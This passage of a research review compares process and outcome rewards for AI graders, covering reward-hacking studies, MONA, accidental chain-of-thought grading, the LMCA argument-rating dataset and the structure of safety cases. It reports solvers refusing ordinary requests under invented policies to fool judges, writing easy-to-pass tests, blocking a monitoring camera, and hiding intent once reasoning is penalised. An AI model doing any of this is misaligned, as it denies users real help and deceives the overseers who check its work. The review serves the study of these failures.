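The test had 1,319 questions, so the ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to be explained by which questions it included. The gap could still come from chance variation between training runs, because Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once. They suggest that the mixture with $\lambda = 0.1$ did worse than rewarding answers alone because the two rewards conflicted. Variation of several points between runs would also explain that result.

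On 45 questions examined closely, the solver rewarded only for steps had the lowest share of valid reasoning, contrary to the abstract's claim that process rewards make reasoning more valid. Its solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, which looks like padding despite the length penalty.

The experiment also had no learned grader. It matched steps against a reference solution, which is a kind of answer check applied to each line, and the last line of a GSM8K solution normally contains the final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's main worry, that solvers exploit a learned grader's mistakes. It suggests that frequent, accurate feedback helps a very small model on easy problems that already have written step-by-step solutions.

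*Rewarding the Scientific Process* moves away from mathematics and uses a learned grader, DataPRM, to judge AI agents that analyse data by writing and running code. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters. General process graders did badly on this task because they missed code that ran without an error message but gave the wrong result, and because they penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error. DataPRM can run code to check a result, and it gives a correctable mistake a score of 0.5 instead of 0.

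The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter solver with a reward that was half the final outcome and half the average step score. They also replaced the last step's score with the true outcome whenever the two disagreed. For a solution of $T$ steps, a wrong answer can then earn at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

and a right answer earns at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

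With five steps, these limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Any correct attempt therefore ranks above any incorrect one, so the outcome has priority, as it does in VeriGate. The grader's step scores only rank attempts with the same outcome.

The solver scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and outperformed a solver rewarded only for outcomes. With outcome rewards alone, the solver's attempts became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. The step scores kept the attempts more varied. This extends the evidence for process rewards to a task where the grader can test the work by running it, which it usually can't do with a written argument.

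These replies answer part of DeepSeek's case. A learned process grader can help as long as an answer check overrules it, but neither VeriGate nor DataPRM shows how to use such a grader where no answer check exists.

### Reasoning judges and invented policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training without an answer check, using ordinary chatbot requests as tasks. They treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct, on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller graders to imitate these scores, used those graders to reward solvers, and had the large model score the solvers' answers. Some graders gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

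Agreement with the large model did not predict which graders would work as rewards. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter grader without written reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter grader with written reasoning scored 85.9. Yet solvers trained with the larger grader exploited it. Their scores from that grader kept rising to the maximum, while those from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Bigger graders delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Adding detailed marking criteria raised agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent the collapse either.

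Solvers trained with the reasoning graders got better scores from gpt-oss-120b as training went on, slowly for some 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the best solver, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it used much the same trick in all of them. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that platform policy banned such writing. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request.

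The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, the solver beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to warn it about this pattern, but it still gave the refusals high scores.

Only the Llama solver did this well on Arena-Hard, and newer judges may detect the trick. Still, Liu and colleagues show that a stronger model's approval isn't enough to show that training worked. The second grader in the VeriGate experiment exposed the reward hacking, but here the stronger judges' scores hid it until people read the outputs. The reasoning graders succeeded by the study's own measure, yet the solver trained with them would have given a user nothing useful.

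The graders also needed to learn from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Reasoning graders trained only on its scores agreed with it almost as well, at 85.1 and 86.0, but solvers exploited them in the same way as graders that didn't reason. One possible explanation is that graders trained on the large model's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so solvers trained against them learned to fool gpt-oss-120b.

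### Approving steps before anyone sees the results

Uesato and colleagues argue for process feedback on grounds of safety rather than accuracy. A system rewarded for a measured outcome can gain by tampering with the measurement. If the reward for each action depends only on whether people approve of that action, not on its results, the system gains nothing by later tampering with the measurement.

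The alternative is to watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering that people can detect. A system's influence on its users' preferences, for example, is hard to measure, and decisions that look harmless individually can have a large effect together. Patching the measure also tends to remove the most visible problems first and leave the subtler ones.

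The argument holds only if feedback is independent of outcomes, and step-level feedback often isn't. A person marking a step may defer to the outcome. Labels from sampled endings depend on the final answer, and VeriGate credits each step with the scores of later steps. This does little harm in a mathematics problem because the solver can't change anything outside its own text. But under the same rule, an agent that acts in the world could earn credit for an early action that makes its later actions look better than they are.

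In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines a version of the idea proposed by the writer Holden Karnofsky. The AI proposes a step, and people sometimes audit the proposal before anyone acts on it. Training uses the audit but never the consequences of the step. Byrnes agrees that this solves a narrow problem, because training can't reinforce an action for having gained the AI money or influence.

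Even so, the training rewards proposals that look good to an auditor. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations to become more elaborate over time, then manipulative, and false where auditors can't check them. Human authors can also write to persuade a reviewer, but they don't go through millions of rounds of training on what persuades. Byrnes considers manipulative explanations much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

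A more serious objection is that the AI could develop long-term goals anyway. Auditors care about what a proposal would lead to, so predicting its consequences helps the AI predict what they will approve. Training could therefore produce an AI whose preferences about the future match the auditors' in every audited case but differ in some new situation, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. By the time they differed, a bad audit would come too late. Outcome rewards carry the same risk, so the objection is a reason for further safeguards rather than for preferring outcomes.

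Byrnes also thinks the method would make AI much less capable. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what tempering temperature its factory uses. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is a good idea. For the training to work, the auditor would have to pick out that question from thousands of similar ones, which could take almost as much work as the project itself. An AI could also never learn to act well for reasons its auditors don't understand. DeepSeek's results support Byrnes's claim about capability, since R1-Zero improved so much with no human judgment of its steps. But Byrnes's argument assumes that future AI will rely on a particular kind of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes worries that there may be good answers to these objections.

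The approach now has another name, MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a step more likely if it increases the total of present and future rewards,

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

whereas MONA uses only $r_t + a_t$, where $a_t$ is an overseer's approval of the step. The overseer can consider what the step is likely to lead to, but training never passes later rewards back to it.

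Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA* (2025). In one of their three settings, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented this by no longer rewarding the choice of tests for the program's later success. In another setting, a simple grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera monitoring its work, and MONA did not.

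These environments are small, and each was built around a known multi-step exploit. MONA offers no protection if a single step fools the overseer, which is what happened with the invented policies. The tests support the argument about tampering but leave Byrnes's objections about cost and long-term goals mostly unresolved.

### Grading the working itself

Rewarding a model for its written reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for finding out what the model is doing. Developers use other models to check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. A process grader that marks down steps for looking wrong could have a similar effect.

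Developers can reduce the risk by choosing which text a grader scores. The helpfulness grader in *DeepSeek-R1* scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Some developers have graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI found that some of its graders could read the reasoning of models in training, and it gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a draft of its investigation. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) covers two main pieces of evidence that this did little harm:

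- **The graders' scores.** Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on them.
- **The models' reasoning.** A score for how well a monitor can use it stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so a 1% effect from seeing it would not be noticeable.

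A small effect could still matter if it fell on rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down each of those attempts, only about one attempt in 67,000 overall would be penalized. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the general score for monitoring would hardly change. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

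OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that rare mentions of misaligned goals might respond differently and suggests testing them directly.

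Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. When it trained Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, 8% of reinforcement learning episodes exposed the models' reasoning to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* mainly criticizes the company's procedures, since Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

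Reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. The OpenAI review describes two ways this can happen. A new model may learn from the outputs of an older model whose reasoning was already unreliable, and rewards for final answers can change how a model writes its reasoning. A developer who grades only the finished solution would avoid the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but would still need to check whether it had changed.

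## Grading arguments on which experts disagree

Most of the graders described so far worked on problems with a correct answer. Many questions in ethics, policy and AI safety have no answer that anyone can look up or test, and experts who have read the same arguments still reach opposite conclusions. For these questions, an outcome label is an expert's verdict, and a process label is an expert's view of a single inference.

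Two philosophers can disagree about a premise even when both have read it carefully, so their disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them made a mistake, as it would in arithmetic. Anyone collecting labels on such premises has to find out which disagreements come from mistakes, and then decide what to do with the rest.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

A project at Redwood Research has come closest to training a grader for such questions. Its paper, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), covers "conceptual" questions, where nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs texts that argue for a position with critiques of those texts. Experts rate the critiques but don't judge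 whether the position is correct.

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection damages a particular argument for it. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, for example, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness does little damage to an argument that explicitly defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

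In one example, the position text claims to derive a moral obligation from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques both object that the premises already contain an "ought":

- One finds it in the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports a belief.
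- The other finds it in the premise that all her beliefs are true, which covers her moral beliefs too. The same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so they would get the same label if only that conclusion were labeled. Claude Opus 4 made roughly this mistake when it gave the bad critique a score of 0.9.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

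| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
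| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the fraction by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling. Suppose the position is that Z follows from either X or Y, which are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X lowers that to 50%, a third less, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. Appeals to authority add no strength, so a critique of dualism based only on the fact that most philosophers reject it would get 0.

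*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Emery Cooper, a researcher on the project, had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The totals imply that more than half of the critiques have only one rating, so matching the expert ratings mostly means matching Cooper's.

About half of the critiques in the first version came from language models. The researchers picked many of these because their best AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly. Raters don't see who wrote a critique but can often guess. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes.

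### Measuring agreement with the experts

The project has used three measures of how well a model's ratings match the experts'. The weighted pairwise ranking error looks at two critiques of the same position. If the expert's overall scores are $r_i > r_j$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the model also ranks } i \text{ above } j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if the model rates them equally} \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if the model ranks } j \text{ above } i \end{cases}$$

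Ranking a pair rated 0.45 and 0.43 in the wrong order gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because a gap that small may be noise. The researchers average the loss within each position and then across positions. Random ratings have an average loss of about 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, had 0.080.

The second measure compares the scores themselves. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's, the loss for a reasonably clear critique is

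$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

Claude Opus 4 scored the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument higher than Cooper did, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. GPT-5's average loss over the dataset was 0.211.

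Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the simpler score now in use as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high would not affect this score or the ranking error. Only the second of the earlier measures tests strict calibration, meaning whether a 0.9 from the model corresponds to about 0.9 from an expert. Because the human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even ideal ratings would score about 85 out of 100.

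Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques to test how much they agreed, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On the second measure, the raters' initial scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since each rater's own scores are part of the final average.

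Many of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion narrowed nearly all of them to within 0.3. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique appealed to people's right to choose where they live. All four raters gave it full marks for centrality, but their overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they disagreed about how far the position already accounted for this objection.

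So the project's premise holds up fairly well among these raters. But they are a small group who work on similar questions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to turn the ratings into a grader. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They had plenty of expert scores but few written explanations, so they couldn't train the model to imitate expert reasoning. Instead they asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. If $p_d$ is the model's probability for digit $d$, its rating is the average

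$$\hat r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p_d$$

A grader that skips written reasoning gives the same rating every time, whereas written reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. Skipping the reasoning raised the untrained Qwen model's ranking error slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's error more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

Training only the average to match the expert would allow odd solutions. A model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 to get 4.5, when the expert meant that the critique was middling. The researchers therefore trained the whole distribution towards a bell curve around the expert's rating $r$, on the same scale as the digits:

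$$q_d \propto e^{-(d-r)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \log p_d$$

With $\sigma = 1$, for example, an expert rating of 6 becomes a target with about 40% probability on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and 5% each on 4 and 8. Training then penalizes a near miss much less than a distant one, which suits ratings that experts can't make precise.

Training adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model. The experiment was repeated with five different splits of the data into training and test sets, with three passes through each training set, one of which had 343 critiques. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the untrained model in all five tests. It closed about half of the untrained model's gap to Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

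Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Untrained model's average score | Scored 0.9 or higher, untrained | Scored 0.9 or higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have been responding to the fluent, confident style of machine-written text. In building LMCA, the researchers had also partly chosen model-written critiques that AI judges overrate, which could explain some of the difference between the first and second rows.

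The judge might have learned that machine-written critiques are usually bad, which is true in this dataset. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the improvement remained. They also translated the critiques into Mandarin, and on these translations the trained judge did worse than the untrained model in two of the five tests. These results make it unlikely that the judge had memorised particular wording, but it could still rely on other cues that survive rewording.

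Three passes through the data turned out to be too few. In a follow-up on one of the five divisions, the researchers made twelve passes through a smaller training set of 262 critiques:

| Ranking error | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

That halved the English error and removed most of the difference between the languages, though it was tested on only one split of the data. Such a large gain from so few ratings suggests that the model could already judge these arguments better than its ratings showed. Fan and colleagues found much the same with outcome labels in mathematics.

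There are two reasons to be cautious about using the judge as a reward. A solver learning to write critiques would soon stop producing obviously bad ones, so the judge would have to rank good critiques, and the experiment provides less evidence about how well it does that. The researchers also expect reward hacking to be a major problem. They haven't yet trained a model against the judge, but the solver that learned to invent policies shows that reward hacking can be severe even when a grader agrees closely with its reference.

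The experiment also does not compare process and outcome supervision. A rating of a critique resembles a process label because it concerns one alleged flaw in an argument. But the experiment did not train a second judge on the experts' verdicts on the positions themselves, so the evidence for rating objections instead of conclusions is how well the raters agree.

### Checking steps against a rulebook

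Medical reviewers have dealt with disagreement by writing down rules. Before combining the results of several clinical trials, they assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or conduct distorted the result. Guidelines from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, divide the assessment into set questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, give rules for judging how a trial assigned patients to groups:

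1. If the trial doesn't report its method, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method wasn't random, the risk is high.
3. If someone could have predicted the next assignment, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

The reviewer goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Pronesti and colleagues used these rules to build Verifiable Process Reward Models, which are programs that check each step and need no learned grader. A solver reads a trial, answers the questions in order and gives a rating. Its reward is

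$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w_t^{\text{n}} s_t^{\text{n}} + w_t^{\text{l}} s_t^{\text{l}}\right) + r_{\text{label}}$$

where $s_t^{\text{n}}$ measures whether step $t$ asks the right question, $s_t^{\text{l}}$ measures whether it gives the right answer, the $w$ terms are fixed weights and $r_{\text{label}}$ rewards a correct final rating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and another copy with the outcome reward alone, using the same algorithm, GRPO. The F1 score below counts each risk rating equally, however rare it is.

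| Test set | Assessments | Accuracy: outcome only | Accuracy: with steps | F1: outcome only | F1: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 1,846 | 81.5% | 87.9% | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBBR Cochrane | 906 | 63.1% | 65.2% | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| RoBBR Non-Cochrane | 2,489 | 56.8% | 60.7% | 45.1 | 47.2 |

Step checks improved F1 most on CochraneForest, which belongs to the same family of datasets as most of the training data. The gain there was the headline 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 and 2.1 points on the two sets from outside that family.

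Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. Without it, F1 on CochraneForest fell from 76.7 to 35.3, barely above the untrained model's 31.6. Solvers trained with the outcome reward alone scored 70.2. Adding a language model to judge the steps lowered the score to 56.1 with one judge and 53.4 with another, although the paper's text describes these judges as an improvement.

The step checks are also not fully objective. The rules set which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, but someone still has to read the trial and decide, for instance, whether the assignments were predictable. A large Llama model supplied those answers after being told the correct final rating and asked to justify it. Rahman and colleagues had found that an annotator who knows the answer tends to excuse flawed steps that lead to it. Two students checked 20 of the model's assessments and agreed with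 96.7% of the labels, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The method works because reviewers have already agreed on what counts as a good assessment. A reviewer might think that a trial with an unreported method deserves "high" instead of "moderate", but a program that enforces the rulebook can't settle an objection to the rulebook itself. For the ethnic-quota proposal, there is no agreed rule for weighing a right to choose one's neighbourhood against equal access to schools. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) presents a similar method that checks individual claims in a model's reasoning, and it also needs true answers to check them against.

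### What to do with a split vote

Suppose five experts grade an argument for approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The argument's third step claims that voters never gain by voting strategically. All five experts mark this step as false, but they disagree on whether to accept the argument. Three accept it because they think its other reasons are good enough, and two reject it because they consider the third step essential.

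**Majority vote.** The simplest option labels the argument "accept" and the step "wrong", and treats both labels as equally certain, even though the second is much more certain. If every level of support among experts in general was equally likely beforehand, a 3 to 2 vote leaves a 34% chance that most experts would reject the argument. After a 5 to 0 vote, the chance that most experts would defend the step is under 2%.

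**Keeping the spread.** The grader can instead learn from the votes themselves. If $p$ is its probability that an expert accepts the argument, the loss is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. A grader that has learned to say 0.99 from majority labels would have a loss of 1.85 here, compared with 0.67 for one that says 0.6. The result is a forecast of how experts will vote, though, and a user could easily mistake it for a 60% chance that the argument is sound.

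Averaging numerical ratings can hide disagreement between experts. If three raters give the false step a centrality of 0.2 and two give it 0.9, the average is 0.48, which is not close to any of their ratings. The bell curve used to train the LMCA judge has the same limitation, because it allows for imprecision around a single rating but not for two groups of raters who disagree. A target built from all five ratings would have two peaks, but it would take about five times as much expert time per item.

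**Modelling each rater.** Some people reject more arguments than others. A simple model gives argument $i$ a quality $q_i$ and rater $j$ a strictness $s_j$:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ accepts argument } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i - s_j)}}$$

If the two raters who rejected the argument have a strictness of 1 and the others −1, an argument of quality 0 has a 27% chance of being accepted by each strict rater and a 73% chance with each lenient one. A 3 to 2 split is then unsurprising and gives little information about this argument in particular. The method needs many arguments that several people have rated, and LMCA's first version had only 25 ratings from one of its six raters. The developer must also decide how strict the grader should be. The simple version misses differences that depend on the subject, such as when a rater is lenient only towards conclusions they share.

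**Asking narrower questions.** The experts in the example agree that the step is false and disagree about whether the conclusion depends on it. Asking the two questions separately gives one unanimous label and one disputed label, so the developer knows exactly where the disagreement lies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes this further by scoring responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights. If $v_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

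$$\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where faults have negative weights. Somebody has to choose the weights, however, and the two experts who rejected the argument would want a much larger penalty for the false step than the other three.

Narrower questions can also create disagreements. LMCA's raters often couldn't tell whether a critique attacked an important claim weakly or an unimportant claim successfully. They found the separate scores for centrality and strength so ambiguous that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements over them and compared only the product of the two.

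For the approval-voting argument, it seems best to ask the experts narrower questions and keep the full spread of their votes. The developer should train the grader with a firm label marking the step as false and a target of 0.6 showing that its importance is disputed. The developer shouldn't get a verdict by multiplying step scores, the method Lightman and colleagues used for mathematics, because the false step would push the product close to zero and the grader would reject an argument that three of the five experts accept.

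Raters should first discuss where they disagree, because many initial disagreements come from misreadings. The LMCA project keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so a developer can check how much the raters influenced one another.

Even a unanimous label can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a research agenda on errors that human judges share, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* page lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five raters reduces the error only as much as averaging

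$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. People who trained in the same field, or who discuss their ratings for eight hours, may well be that similar.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so it would help if a grader could learn to reason well on mathematics and code and then apply that skill to philosophy or safety. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Jacob Pfau of UK AISI describes this as the default plan, in which developers train models where they can check the answers, use them where they can't, and "sort of hope that it works out".

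Models appear to be getting better at this kind of grading. In the 2025 tests on LMCA, newer and larger models were usually better judges than older and smaller ones from the same company. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 60% of which comes from LMCA, have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Developers relied heavily on checkable tasks during this period, but they also changed much else about their models, so the trend isn't proof that skill in mathematics carried over to this kind of grading.

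Cooper and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with less encouraging results. They tested ten pairs of similar models, with and without the "thinking" that developers train mainly on mathematics and code. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were well within the margin of error. Their best guess is that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. However, the models without thinking also wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating, so the test measured only what the extra training added.

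In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate than experiments, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith proposes a less direct route that doesn't require skill at experiments to transfer to conceptual research. AI systems that are good at experiments could do much of the work of testing and improving other systems, including those that do conceptual research.

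UK AISI researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone should rely on transfer. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, and the paper counts judging what an experiment implies about a model's safety as one of these.

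People often cite good writing by AI models as evidence that training on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise, so training on human feedback can explain the improvement. Success at writing is therefore no reason to expect success on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

Developers can also train a model on a carefully chosen substitute task. Suppose they want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily score such designs, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The model may learn a lot about how other models behave, but only as far as the existing tests measure honesty. If the tests are flawed, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without getting better at designing experiments. Nobody would notice, because checking whether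 the skill transfers requires the way to score designs that developers lacked in the first place.

In most fields, later results expose mistaken judgments. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, points out that safety research may lack tasks where it is safe to wait for the outcome. Deploying a model would show whether an argument for its safety was right, but if the argument was wrong, deployment could cause the harm it had ruled out.

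Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make transfer more trustworthy. One is a theory of generalisation that can predict when a skill will carry over. The other is better supervision of the real task, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can judge more easily. They warn that some parts will still be questions that experts disagree on, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Breaking up the task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often that is true.

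They suggest testing both approaches on tasks where somebody knows the truth, such as tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, or finished research whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. LMCA could serve a similar purpose. Researchers could train one copy of a model on step labels from mathematics and another on expert ratings of critiques, then compare the two on critiques that neither has seen. This would measure transfer to expert judgment, but it would still reward a grader for repeating any mistake that the experts share.

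## What can serve as a label for a safety case

LMCA's raters judge one objection to one short argument at a time. A safety case is much longer, and its claims depend on one another, so anyone training a grader on safety cases must first decide which parts to label and what each label means. A verdict on whether the system is actually acceptably safe is closest to an outcome label, while a verdict on one inference or one use of evidence is closest to a process label.

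### The parts of a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Writers often draw a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The two claims in the table below come from that template, and the other entries are illustrations.

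| Part | Example | Closest term in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Final answer |
| Sub-claim | It would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks | Intermediate result |
| Inference | If all the sub-claims are true, so is the top claim | Step |
| Evidence | The model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks | Data given in the problem |
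| Assumption | Real attacks resemble the tasks | Condition given in the problem |
| Defeater | The model may have failed on purpose | Reported error |

In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these trees, evidence is a reference to data or results and contains no claim. The result "3 of 40" may be accurate and still not support the claim "it would not help attackers", so the step from the result to the claim needs a label.

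### A tree is not a chain

Lightman and colleagues multiply step scores because one wrong step spoils a proof. Some parts of a safety case work like this, but others back each other up. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The argument has two branches:

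- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the confidence that it lacks at least one is

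$$1 - (1-0.8)(1-0.8) = 0.96$$

whereas multiplying the two scores would give 0.64. The first branch has no such backup. If the reviewer is only 70% confident in it, confidence in the whole argument falls to about 67%, however good the tests were. A rule for combining labels therefore has to follow the shape of the tree.

A conclusion can be more certain than any of the claims directly beneath it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, the third of which is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Each of the four sub-claims under it supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", on grounds such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may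 recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the reasons together. A reviewer has to label the independence of the reasons separately, because it isn't part of any one sub-claim.

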